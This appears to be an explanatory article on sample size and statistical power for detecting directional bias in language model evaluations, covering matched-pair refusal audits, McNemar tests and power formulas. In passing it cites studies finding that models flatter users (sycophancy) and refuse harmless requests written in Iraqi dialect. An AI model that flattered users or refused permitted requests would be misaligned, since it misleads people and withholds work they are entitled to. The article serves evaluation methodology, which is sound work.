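# Sample size and statistical power for detecting directional bias in language model evaluations

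## Directional bias and statistical power explained

A language model shows directional bias when its answers systematically favor one of two sides. The sides might be two nationalities, two political parties, or a human user and an AI agent that makes the same request. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size if that bias exists. A model's answers vary by chance, so a small sample can hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist. The power of an evaluation therefore depends heavily on how many answers it collects.

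### An auditor counts refusals

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model refuses requests about side A more readily than the same requests about side B. The auditor writes 400 matched pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair are identical except for the side they name, and the auditor sends each one to the model once. Each sampled response to a prompt is called a rollout. The model complies with both requests in 350 pairs and refuses both in 10. It refuses only the request about A in 30 pairs and only the request about B in 10.

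Refusal is the minority response here, the less frequent of the two possible responses. B is the reference condition, so the base rate of refusal is 5% (20 of 400 requests), compared with 10% for A (40 of 400). The difference comes entirely from the discordant pairs, those whose two prompts received different responses. There are 40 of these, a discordance rate of 10%, and they split 75:25 against A, with the model refusing only A's prompt in 30 pairs and only B's in 10. If they had split 20 to 20, the model would have been just as inconsistent but would have shown no directional bias.

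*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) reports a real audit of this kind. It sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and varied the nationalities involved, the language, and whether the user was a human or an AI agent. Its index of direction is (b − c)/(b + c), where b is the number of prompts whose verdict moves towards refusal in the tested condition and c is the number whose verdict moves away from it. The auditor's counts of 30 and 10 give an index of 0.5. *PowerBench* found a similar index, 0.42 to 0.53 depending on the type of request, when an AI agent rather than a human asked for help with shifting power, which means that 71% to 76% of the changed verdicts moved towards refusing the agent.

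The apparent size of a bias depends on how it is measured. In the same study, mean refusal rates for the US side and the China side differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, even though individual models leaned toward one side on the power-shifting requests more than chance would explain. Averaging across models lets opposite leans cancel, and a difference in raw rates is also diluted by the pairs in which both sides got the same outcome.

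These numbers concern only whether a lean exists and how large it is, not whether it is unfair. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They used "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, and held that whether the shift is wrong depends on the task. Martorell and colleagues likewise point out that one could want models to be warier of handing power to AI agents. The term also covers cases that don't involve social groups. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), directional bias means that a model consistently grades essays too high or too low.

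### Six flips of a coin

If the model has no directional bias, a discordant pair is as likely to go against A as against B, like the flip of a fair coin. Coin flips can therefore illustrate the remaining terms.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, which in this case means that the coin is fair. Before flipping the coin six times, the tester decides to call it biased only if all six flips agree. A fair coin produces six heads or six tails in 2 of the 64 possible sequences, so the tester would wrongly call a fair coin biased 3.1% of the time. The significance level is the highest false alarm rate the tester will accept, by convention 0.05. A looser rule that also counted five out of six would exceed that level, because a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided in 14 of the 64 sequences, or 22%.

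Now suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The effect size, the distance of the truth from the null hypothesis, is 25 percentage points. The probability of six heads in a row is then 0.75⁶, or about 0.18 (six tails add practically nothing). This probability is the power of the test, so the tester fails to detect this large bias more than four times in five.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest bias that a design detects with the chosen power, by convention 0.80. For the six-flip test, solving p⁶ = 0.80 gives p ≈ 0.96, so the test reliably detects only coins that land heads at least about 96% of the time.

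Sample size, effect, significance level and power are therefore four parts of one relation, and any three of them fix the fourth:

| Solved for | Flips | True share of heads | Significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Effect | 6 | 96% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Significance level | 6 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sample size | 30 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The row for the significance level shows that raising this level increases power without more data, but also produces more false positives. To detect the 75% coin at least 80% of the time with six flips, the tester must call every result other than three heads and three tails a bias. The power is then 0.87 rather than exactly 0.80, because flips come in whole numbers. This test would wrongly flag a fair coin as biased 69% of the time. With the biased coin, the tester would wrongly name tails as the favoured side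 in about 4% of runs.

In practice, auditors set the significance level and power by convention, and their budget often determines the sample size. The effect size is harder to set because nobody knows it before the experiment. An auditor can instead choose the smallest directional bias that would matter and plan the evaluation to detect a bias of that size.

In large samples, halving the size of a bias quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. Arcuschin and colleagues give minimum detectable effects for their design, assuming that 20% of matched pairs are discordant: 8.9 percentage points with 200 pairs, 4.4 with 800 and 3.1 with 1,600. The required sample size depends on how large the bias is relative to the noise. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the number of essays needed for the 95% confidence interval for the average grading error to exclude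 zero was typically 5 on one dataset, but 515 in one setting on another. These figures record when the interval excluded zero in a particular dataset, so a new sample of the same size would not necessarily detect the bias 80% of the time.

A directional bias, which is a property of the model, is easy to confuse with a one-sided test, which is an analyst's choice to look for a lean towards one side only. A one-sided test needs less data to detect a lean towards that side. For example, a fair coin has a 1/32 (0.031) probability of landing heads five times in five flips, so that result is significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test for heads. A two-sided test also counts five tails, which raises the p-value to 0.063, so the same result is not significant.

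A one-sided test needs a smaller sample than a two-sided test, but it is justified only if the analyst chooses the direction in advance and would disregard a bias in the other direction. Choosing the direction after seeing the results doubles the false positive rate. Auditors can also guess the direction wrong. Martorell and colleagues expected geopolitical bias to follow the country of a model's developer, but found the same direction of bias in American and Chinese models. A two-sided test is therefore the sensible default for an audit.

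### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a language model evaluation through both the prompts the auditor happened to write and the response the model happened to sample for each, whereas a coin has only one source of chance. A different set of 400 requests would have given somewhat different counts, and so would sending the same 400 again. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. He then splits the score on each question into the average the model would reach over endless repeats and a random remainder. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of that work, calls the effect of question choice the "luck of the draw".

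Setting a model's temperature, the parameter that controls the randomness of sampling, to zero does not fully eliminate variation in its outputs. They still vary because of how a provider batches requests, for example, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Many evaluation pipelines nonetheless treat models as deterministic functions. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, attributes unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons to this mismatch.

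Whether the choice of prompts counts as noise depends on the claim. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to bias. An auditor who claims only that the model was biased on these 400 requests needs to account only for chance in the sampled responses. Most auditors want to claim that the model is biased on requests of this kind, so they also need to account for chance in the choice of prompts. Running more rollouts per prompt reduces only the noise from sampling responses.

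### How power analysis reached model evaluation

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) showed that researchers in language processing made little use of power analysis, which was already long established in psychology and medicine. In the paper's worked example, two models take the same test and agree on 90% of the items. The newer model's true accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, so it alone is right on 6% of items and the older one alone on 4%. The power to detect that difference is about 0.25 with 500 items and nearly 0.80 with 2,000.

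The same example applies to an auditor who compares the two sides of matched pairs instead of two models. With 500 pairs and 10% discordance, the auditor would get about 50 discordant pairs, split roughly 30 to 20. The auditor would miss a real bias of that size three times out of four.

Underpowered tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. In the 500-item example, the differences that reach significance are on average 1.9 times the true difference, because only samples that happen to show an unusually large difference reach significance. The six-flip test is the extreme case. Its result is significant only when all six flips match, so every significant result is a 100:0 split, however mild the coin's real bias. Card and colleagues conclude that a significant result from an underpowered experiment deserves suspicion too.

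They then estimated that SST-2, a widely used sentiment classification test with 1,821 items, had a minimum detectable effect of about 1 percentage point, while papers claiming a new best result reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Of the human rating experiments they examined from one 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. To address this, they proposed simulation, in which a researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets that contain it, runs the planned test on each, and counts the share of significant results. They advise repeating this for a range of plausible effects, since the true one is unknown.

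Miller brought closed formulas to language model evaluations four years later. At the conventional significance level and power, his sample-size formula amounts to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where n is the number of independent questions, δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the score difference on a single question, with both sources of chance included. The 1.96 comes from the significance level of 0.05 and the 0.84 from the power of 0.80. With V = 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, the answer is about 969 questions. Miller had in mind two models that answer the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model that answers two versions of each question.

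The use of statistical tests in evaluations remains uneven. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends too early to show what effect Miller's paper had. More recently, *evalci* (2026) introduced a software library for such tests and applied it to a public leaderboard of many models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

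When researchers report power, it is often low. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studies whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, reports a power of 0.33, calculated with Card and colleagues' script. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reviews earlier audits of the brands that models recommend. Those audits asked each question five times, which gave a single comparison a power of 0.15 to 0.19 under one standard test, even for large effects.

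The timing of a power calculation matters as much as its result. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, reports an advance calculation that distinguishing 50% from 57% would take 796 observations per condition. The study ended with 18,984 valid matched pairs. The calculation assumed independent observations, but repeated measurements are not independent, so the paper treats it as a rough benchmark.

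*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports "achieved" power, which ranges from 0.42 to 0.80 for comparisons within single models. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from an experiment's own results because the figure only restates the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of data at least as extreme as those observed. The sycophancy paper also states the smallest effect that 200 responses per group can detect with 80% power, which is more useful. Near a 50% rate, that effect works out to a difference of roughly 14 percentage points.

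Official guidance is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells evaluators to choose the number of test items by power analysis where possible, and to run several trials per item. But its guidance mainly concerns capability tests and leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An audit that counts refusals by side is a propensity evaluation.

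## How many informative answers the basic test needs

### One calculation for two designs

An auditor who counts refusals learns about direction only from discordant pairs. Another common design puts both sides into a single question. For example, the auditor describes two applicants, one from side A and one from side B, gives no evidence about either, and asks which one lied on a form. The correct answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. If the model names an applicant anyway, that answer is informative in the same sense as a discordant pair.

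Either way, the auditor has m informative answers, each against either A or B. Without directional bias, each is a fair coin flip, so the number against A follows a binomial distribution with m trials and a probability of 1/2. Statisticians call this an exact binomial test for committed answers and an exact McNemar test for discordant pairs, but the arithmetic is the same. A result of 30 against 10 has a p-value of about 0.002 whether the 40 answers are the discordant pairs among 400 or the committed answers among 60.

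The flip is fair even when some requests are much riskier than others. Suppose the model refuses a particular request with probability r, whichever side it names. It then refuses only A's version with probability r(1 − r) and only B's version with probability (1 − r)r, which are equal for every r. The test therefore needs no separate estimate of the refusal rate and is valid with a single rollout per prompt, as *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, points out. The paper also notes that the test can miss leans in opposite directions on different prompts, because they can cancel. For committed answers, the auditor has to alternate the order of the applicants, because a model that tends to pick whichever comes first would seem biased if A were always listed first.

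Pairs with matching outcomes drop out of the calculation, however many there are. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of selecting video frames for a model on 200 questions. The two methods differed in whether they led to a correct answer on only 35 questions, with one method succeeding on 18 and the other on 17. The paper treats 35, not 200, as the effective sample size.

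### A p-value by hand

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a small invented example that is easy to adapt to refusals. In the refusal version, 11 of 20 matched pairs have the same outcome on both sides. The model refuses only A's request in 8 pairs and only B's in 1, leaving 9 informative answers.

Nine fair flips can produce 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences. One of these contains no answer against B, and nine contain exactly one, one for each position it could take. So 10 of the 512 sequences are at least as lopsided against A as the observed 8-to-1 result. A two-sided test also counts the 10 mirror-image sequences against B, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039, which is below 0.05. With one more answer against B, the result would be 8 to 2 and the p-value would be 0.109.

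In general, with b answers against A and c against B,

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ

where m = b + c, k is the smaller of b and c, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of m. When b equals c, the p-value is simply 1.

A two-sided exact test needs at least six informative answers to reach significance at the 0.05 level. The most lopsided result possible with m informative answers has a p-value of 2/2ᵐ, which is 0.063 for five answers and 0.031 for six, as in the coin example. With six, all the answers must fall the same way. A result can still be significant with one contrary answer if m is at least 9, with two if m is at least 12, and with three if m is at least 15.

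Counts this small are common. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests how the wording of requests affects email agents, made 114 comparisons on one dataset. The median comparison had 18 discordant pairs, and 20 comparisons had fewer than 10.

### From a split to a sample size

Planning an audit requires the reverse calculation, which finds how large m must be for the test to detect a given split. Let q be the true share of informative answers on the favoured side, the one that gets more of them. For a 75:25 split, q is 0.75. A normal approximation gives a formula for m in three steps.

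If there is no bias, the observed share varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√m. The test therefore reports a bias in the expected direction once the observed share exceeds

0.5 + z_(α/2) × 0.5/√m

where z_(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 0.05.

If the true share is q, the observed share varies around q instead, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/m). For the test to succeed with the chosen power, the threshold has to lie z_β of these standard deviations below q, where z_β is 0.84 for a power of 0.80:

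q − z_β × √(q(1 − q)/m) = 0.5 + z_(α/2) × 0.5/√m

Multiplying by √m, collecting terms and squaring gives

m = ((0.5 × z_(α/2) + z_β × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

For a 75:25 split, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.433, or about 1.344. Dividing by 0.25 and squaring gives 28.9, so the auditor needs 29 informative answers. A 60:40 split requires 194. The numerator hardly changes for mild biases, so m is roughly 2 / (q − 0.5)².

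Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, derive the same approximation for any null proportion and recommend starting from it when searching for the exact sample size. The table compares the formula's result with the exact sample size found by such a search, which is the smallest m that gives the exact two-sided test a power of at least 0.80. The last column applies the formula to a one-sided test.

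| True split | Formula, two-sided | Exact test, two-sided | Formula, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 783 | 786 | 617 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 199 | 153 |
| 65:35 | 85 | 90 | 67 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 49 | 37 |
| 75:25 | 29 | 30 | 23 |
| 80:20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 90:10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of answers needed, usually by a handful. The shortfall matters little at 60:40 but is a sizeable fraction of the total at 90:10, where the exact calculation is easy anyway. A power of 0.90 replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and raises the requirement to 38 answers for 75:25 and 259 for 60:40. An audit of many biases needs a stricter significance level, which also raises the requirement.

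These figures count only informative answers, so the number of pairs or questions to send is larger, often much larger. Medical researchers use the same two steps, calculating the number of discordant pairs first and then the total number of pairs. *Determinants of infant mortality in community of Gilgel Gibe Field Research Center*, a matched study in Ethiopia, gives the formula using an odds ratio ψ, which corresponds to q/(1 − q). A 75:25 split is an odds ratio of 3, and both versions of the formula give the same m.

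The number of discordant pairs needed grows without limit as the split approaches 50:50. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two models that disagreed on 241 benchmark questions and split them 121 to 120. If that were the true split, the formula would give a requirement of about 456,000 discordant pairs. The paper puts the total number of questions needed at about 2.4 million, but advises reading that figure only as "far beyond resolution".

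The smallest true split that a design reliably detects is more lopsided than the smallest observed split that counts as significant. With 35 informative answers, a result of 24 to 11 (69%) is significant (p = 0.041). But a model whose true split is 69:31 would produce a result at least that lopsided only a little more than half the time. For the test to have a power of 0.80 with 35 answers, the true split has to be about 74:26.

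### Why one more answer can lower the power

The exact test generally becomes more powerful as the number of informative answers grows, but not with every additional answer. The next table shows its power against a 75:25 split and the largest number of contrary answers that still leaves the result significant.

| Informative answers | Contrary answers allowed | Actual false positive rate | Power at 75:25 |
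|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 0.036 | 0.750 |
| 29 | 8 | 0.024 | 0.713 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.043 | 0.803 |
| 31 | 9 | 0.029 | 0.771 |
| 32 | 9 | 0.020 | 0.737 |
| 33 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.819 |
| 34 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.789 |
| 35 | 11 | 0.041 | 0.858 |

The allowance for contrary results must be a whole number. It is 8 for both 28 and 29 answers, so the 29th answer only adds another chance of a contrary result, and the power falls. At 30 answers the allowance rises to 9 and the power jumps. The false positive rate rises and falls in the same pattern but stays below 0.05, so the exact test is nearly always stricter than its nominal level.

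SAS, a statistical software company, illustrates the pattern with a one-sided test of whether late flights have fallen from 30% to 20%. The power first passes 0.80 at 119 flights, falls to 0.76 at 122, and stays above 0.80 only from 130. SAS suggests 130 as the more conservative choice. By the same reasoning, an auditor looking for a 75:25 split should plan for 35 informative answers rather than 30.

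The margin is particularly useful in an audit because the auditor chooses how many requests to send, but not how many informative answers come back. Someone flipping a coin can stop at exactly 30 flips, but an auditor can't set the number of informative answers that precisely, so there is no point in aiming for a peak in the sawtooth power curve.

### Testing in one direction

A one-sided test puts the whole false positive allowance on one side, so 1.64 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The test then needs about a fifth fewer informative answers, 153 instead of 194 at 60:40. At 75:25, Krishnamoorthy and Peng's exact figures are 23 for the one-sided test and 30 for the two-sided test. If the lean is in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so a reader who distrusts the choice of direction can double it.

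It might be reasonable to fix the direction in advance if an earlier audit found a lean that way, or if the question is itself directional, such as whether a new safety filter increased refusals for side A. Once the direction is fixed, a lean the other way doesn't count as a finding, however large it is.

*Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which introduces a way for language models to exchange information without text, illustrates this. It uses a one-sided exact McNemar test to check whether each version beats a competing method, and marks significant gains with asterisks. The smallest version scored 4.2 percentage points below the competitor on a benchmark of 5,632 questions and 7.8 points below it on another of 1,150, but neither loss is marked because the test can only detect gains. This is defensible when the only question is whether a new method is better. In a bias audit, the same test could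 not detect even an extreme lean in the unexpected direction, which few auditors could leave unreported if they saw it.

### Exact, mid-p and normal-approximation methods

The exact test has two common alternatives. The first is the normal approximation, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum and compares the result with 1.96. For counts of 30 and 10, this gives 20/√40, or 3.16. The standard McNemar function in the statistical language R uses this approximation, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The second is the mid-p test, which adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one but counts the observed result at half its probability.

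| Result | Exact p | Mid-p | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 16 to 6 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 30 to 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The mid-p value equals the exact p-value for a result with one more answer on the larger side. In the table, for example, the mid-p value for 7 to 1 equals the exact p-value for 8 to 1. The minimum of six answers therefore applies only to the exact test. Five unanimous answers are enough under mid-p, and four are enough under the normal approximation.

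The choice of test depends on how often each gives a false positive. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated this for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 matched pairs and a nominal level of 5%. The exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios but was never above 5.4%, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. Because the exact test is so conservative, it needs more pairs. With a difference of 25 percentage points between the two sides, reaching a power of 0.80 took an average of 49 pairs with the exact test, 43 with mid-p and 42 with the normal approximation. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against using the exact test in any situation.

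That advice is a little too sweeping for an audit with few informative answers. The error rates behind it are averages over studies with different numbers of discordant pairs, including many with too few to reach significance. With exactly five informative answers, an unbiased model produces a unanimous result 6.25% of the time, and the mid-p test would call every such result a bias. The exact test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any number of informative answers. That seems worth the lost power for a public claim that rests on a handful of answers. With 30 or more, the mid-p test is a reasonable choice, provided the auditor makes it before seeing the data. An auditor might be tempted to choose afterwards by a result like the 16-to-6 split in the table, from a cancer trial that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, which is significant at the 5% level under the mid-p test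 but not the exact test.

Recent evaluations differ in which test they use. *Lost in the Request* uses the exact test because its counts are small, and argues that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples all the items, would make a few events in the same direction look like a stable average. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows an older convention, using the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a normal approximation with a "continuity correction" above that. Fagerland and colleagues also reject the corrected version, because it approximates the exact test and is just as conservative. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attached images affect refusals, prints both discordant counts beside every exact p-value, so readers can rerun the test with whichever method they prefer. Other audits would do well to follow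 this practice.

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed, can also be unreliable when an evaluation has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often these intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single model's accuracy contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain.

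Suppose six of six informative answers go against A. The usual interval for the true share runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with simple Bayesian intervals, runs from 61% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all possible shares as equally likely beforehand starts at 59%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice, starts at 54%. For the original auditor's 30 of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%, so the bias is clear but its size is still uncertain.

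Bowyer and colleagues seem more critical of the normal approximation than Fagerland and colleagues because the two studies examined different uses of it. The usual confidence interval estimates the standard deviation from the data, and that estimate shrinks toward zero when nearly all the answers go the same way. The McNemar test instead uses the standard deviation under the null hypothesis, which is known. The Wilson interval is based on the same idea, which is why it works well in small samples.

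Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size at which the usual methods become safe, although their title mentions "a few hundred datapoints". The relevant sample size in a bias audit is the number of informative answers, so an evaluation with 2,000 pairs but only 20 discordant ones has a small sample.

### The Qistas protocol

*Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) applies most of this to a planned fairness audit. It is a protocol for testing how language models treat a country's social, religious and regional groups, starting with Iraq. Alseelawi and Aljumaily registered their hypotheses before running any model.

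One part of the audit measures refusals. It sends a model two legitimate requests that differ only in the group they name, repeats each three times, and takes the majority outcome. An exact two-sided McNemar test then compares the two sides. Because nobody can know the number of discordant pairs in advance, the authors calculated the smallest split that the test would detect with a power of 0.80 for a range of possibilities:

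| Discordant pairs | Smallest detectable split | Discordance rate with 30 pairs | Discordance rate with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 | 20% | 12% |
| 9 | 91:9 | 30% | 18% |
| 12 | 87:13 | 40% | 24% |
| 15 | 84:16 | 50% | 30% |
| 20 | 80:20 | – | 40% |
| 25 | 77:23 | – | 50% |

The original plan had 30 refusal pairs. At an assumed discordance rate of 30%, these would yield nine discordant pairs, enough to detect only a split of 91:9 or worse. Alseelawi and Aljumaily judged that 30 pairs would catch only flagrant one-sidedness and raised the number to 50, which brings the detectable split to 84:16. The change adds 60 responses per model for humans to check. They acknowledge that even 50 pairs will find only strong asymmetries. Detecting a 75:25 split takes about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 would have to be discordant.

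Another part of the protocol uses committed answers to test for stereotypes. In one illustrative item, two students from different provinces apply for a scholarship, one file is late, and the model must say whose it was. The options are the two students and "cannot be determined", which is correct. The protocol does not compare the share of stereotypical answers with one third, the rate for a model that picks an option at random, because this could flag a model that has no directional bias. For example, a model that never abstains and picks between the two students by coin toss is overconfident but unbiased. It gives the stereotypical answer half the time, so with 60 questions a test against one third would flag it as biased 82% of the time.

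The error can also hide a bias. Suppose a model abstains on 45 of 60 questions and gives the stereotypical answer on the other 15. Its overall rate is 25%, which is below one third and looks unbiased, even though every answer that commits to a side follows the stereotype. Qistas therefore drops the abstentions, tests the committed answers against one half, and reports the rate of commitment separately.

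Counting only committed answers shrinks the sample. If the model commits on all 60 questions, the test can detect a stereotypical share of 66%. If it commits on 30, the share has to be 72%, and on 20 it has to be 80%. These figures are for a one-sided test, and the justification given is that the direction of each stereotype was predicted in advance. The test of whether models refuse requests in Iraqi dialect more often than the same requests in standard Arabic is also one-sided, because an earlier benchmark by the same researchers had found models refusing harmless dialect questions. The test for refusals by group is two-sided because no direction was predicted. With 20 committed answers, a one-sided test requires 15 stereotypical answers, the same number as a two-sided test, because 14 of 20 has a one-sided p-value of 0.058.

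Qistas describes a design but reports no model results. Its question bank was unfinished at publication, with 16 of the 50 refusal pairs written. At the assumed discordance rate, those 16 would produce about five discordant pairs, one fewer than the minimum for a significant result.

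## Sizing comparisons of matched prompts

The number of pairs an audit has to send is roughly the number of informative answers it needs divided by the discordance rate. If an audit needs 29 informative answers and one matched pair in ten is discordant, it needs about 290 pairs. Auditors often start from a difference in rates rather than a particular split. For example, they may decide that a gap of 5 percentage points between the refusal rates for side A and side B would matter.

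### The formula for matched pairs

The number of pairs needed to detect a difference in rates is

N = (z_(α/2) × √d + z_β × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where N is the number of matched pairs, δ is the difference between the two response rates (0.05 for 5 percentage points) and d is the discordance rate. As before, z_(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 0.80. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a software manual, gives this formula for a one-sided test and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. The two-sided version only replaces α with α/2.

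It comes from scoring each pair +1 if the model refuses only A's request, −1 if it refuses only B's, and 0 if both get the same response. The average score is δ. The variance of a single score is d − δ², which equals d when there is no bias (δ = 0). The rest of the derivation is the same as for the number of informative answers, with the no-bias variance setting the threshold and the variance under the bias setting the power.

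The split follows from the same two quantities. The model refuses only A's request in (d + δ)/2 of the pairs and only B's in (d − δ)/2, so A's share of the discordant pairs is

q = 1/2 + δ/(2d)

or, the other way round, δ = d(2q − 1). The original auditor had a discordance rate of 10% and a difference of 5 points, which gives a q of 0.75, the 75:25 split.

For those values the formula gives 312 pairs. The auditor sent 400, enough for a power of about 0.89 against a bias of that size. The formula's figure is a little higher than the 290 from simple division because the number of discordant pairs is random. With 290 pairs the auditor would get 29 discordant ones on average but could easily get 24 or 34, and a shortfall lowers power more than an equal surplus raises it. According to SAS, Connor's formula tends to give slightly too many pairs, while a somewhat more accurate alternative can give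 too few.

The stricter exact test needs a few more pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* simulated comparisons designed for a power of 0.80 and found that the exact test's median power was 0.76.

### Two independent sets of prompts

Sometimes the two sides can't share prompts. The auditor may be working from logs of real requests, in which nobody asked the same thing about both sides. The number of prompts needed in each set is then

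n = (z_(α/2) × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)))² / δ²

where p_A and p_B are the response rates for the two sides, p̄ is their average and δ is p_A − p_B. Discordance plays no role here, because there are no pairs.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* works through a case with rates of 65% and 60% that allows the two designs to be compared. Independent sets need 1,471 prompts each. The number of matched pairs depends on how closely the two responses in a pair go together, which the correlation ρ measures. It is 0 if the response to one prompt gives no information about the response to the other, and close to 1 if the two nearly always match. The correlation and the two rates determine the discordance rate:

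d = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A) − 2ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

With a correlation of 0.30, d is 0.26 + 0.21 − 0.14 = 0.33, and the audit needs about 1,030 pairs. Connor's formula gives 1,034, and the paper, which uses the variance d − δ² throughout, gets 1,028. The paired design therefore takes about 2,060 prompts, compared with about 2,940 for the independent design.

The next table keeps the rates at 65% and 60% and changes only the correlation.

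| Correlation within pairs | Discordance rate | Split of discordant pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 55:45 | 1,474 |
| 0.30 | 33% | 58:42 | 1,034 |
| 0.50 | 24% | 61:39 | 740 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 76:24 | 300 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 100:0 | 155 |

The same 5-point difference can therefore require from about 150 to 1,500 pairs, so a plan that states only the two rates is incomplete. Stata's sample-size command, documented in *power pairedproportions*, accordingly requires users to supply a correlation if they enter the two overall rates instead of the two discordant shares. The last row shows the lowest possible discordance rate for these rates, which equals the difference between them and occurs when every discordant pair goes the same way. The formula is least accurate in that row because only about eight discordant pairs are expected.

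### Where the gain from pairing comes from

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed because some requests are more likely to be refused than others, whichever side they name. A model might refuse a request for help with a forged document almost every time and a request for a recipe almost never. With independent sets, one side may by chance get more of the requests that are likely to be refused, and the test has to allow for that. Pairing removes this source of noise because both sides get the same requests.

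How much pairing helps depends on how widely the probability of refusal varies across requests. Let r be the probability that the model refuses a given request. If naming A or B makes no difference, the correlation within pairs is the variance of r across requests divided by r̄(1 − r̄), where r̄ is the average of r. If the model has a 50% chance of refusing each request, r doesn't vary, so the correlation is zero and pairing doesn't help. If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is one third. The correlation reaches 1 only if the model always refuses some requests and never refuses the others.

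Pairing doesn't reduce the variance from random sampling, because the model samples the two responses separately. Miller makes the same point about comparisons between models, where pairing reduces the variance as long as the models agree to some extent on which questions are hard. He calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra data.

Pairs are worth using even when the correlation is close to zero, because they ensure that both sides face the same mix of requests. Two sets written separately may differ in tone or difficulty, and increasing the sample size does not correct for this. If pairs are impractical, the auditor can write one pool of requests and randomly choose which side each one names.

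To benefit from pairing, the auditor also has to analyze the data as pairs. If the auditor collects 1,034 pairs in the 65% and 60% case but compares the two overall rates as if they came from independent sets, the power falls from 0.80 to about 0.68. The false positive rate also falls, to about 2%, so the main risk of this mistake is missing a real bias.

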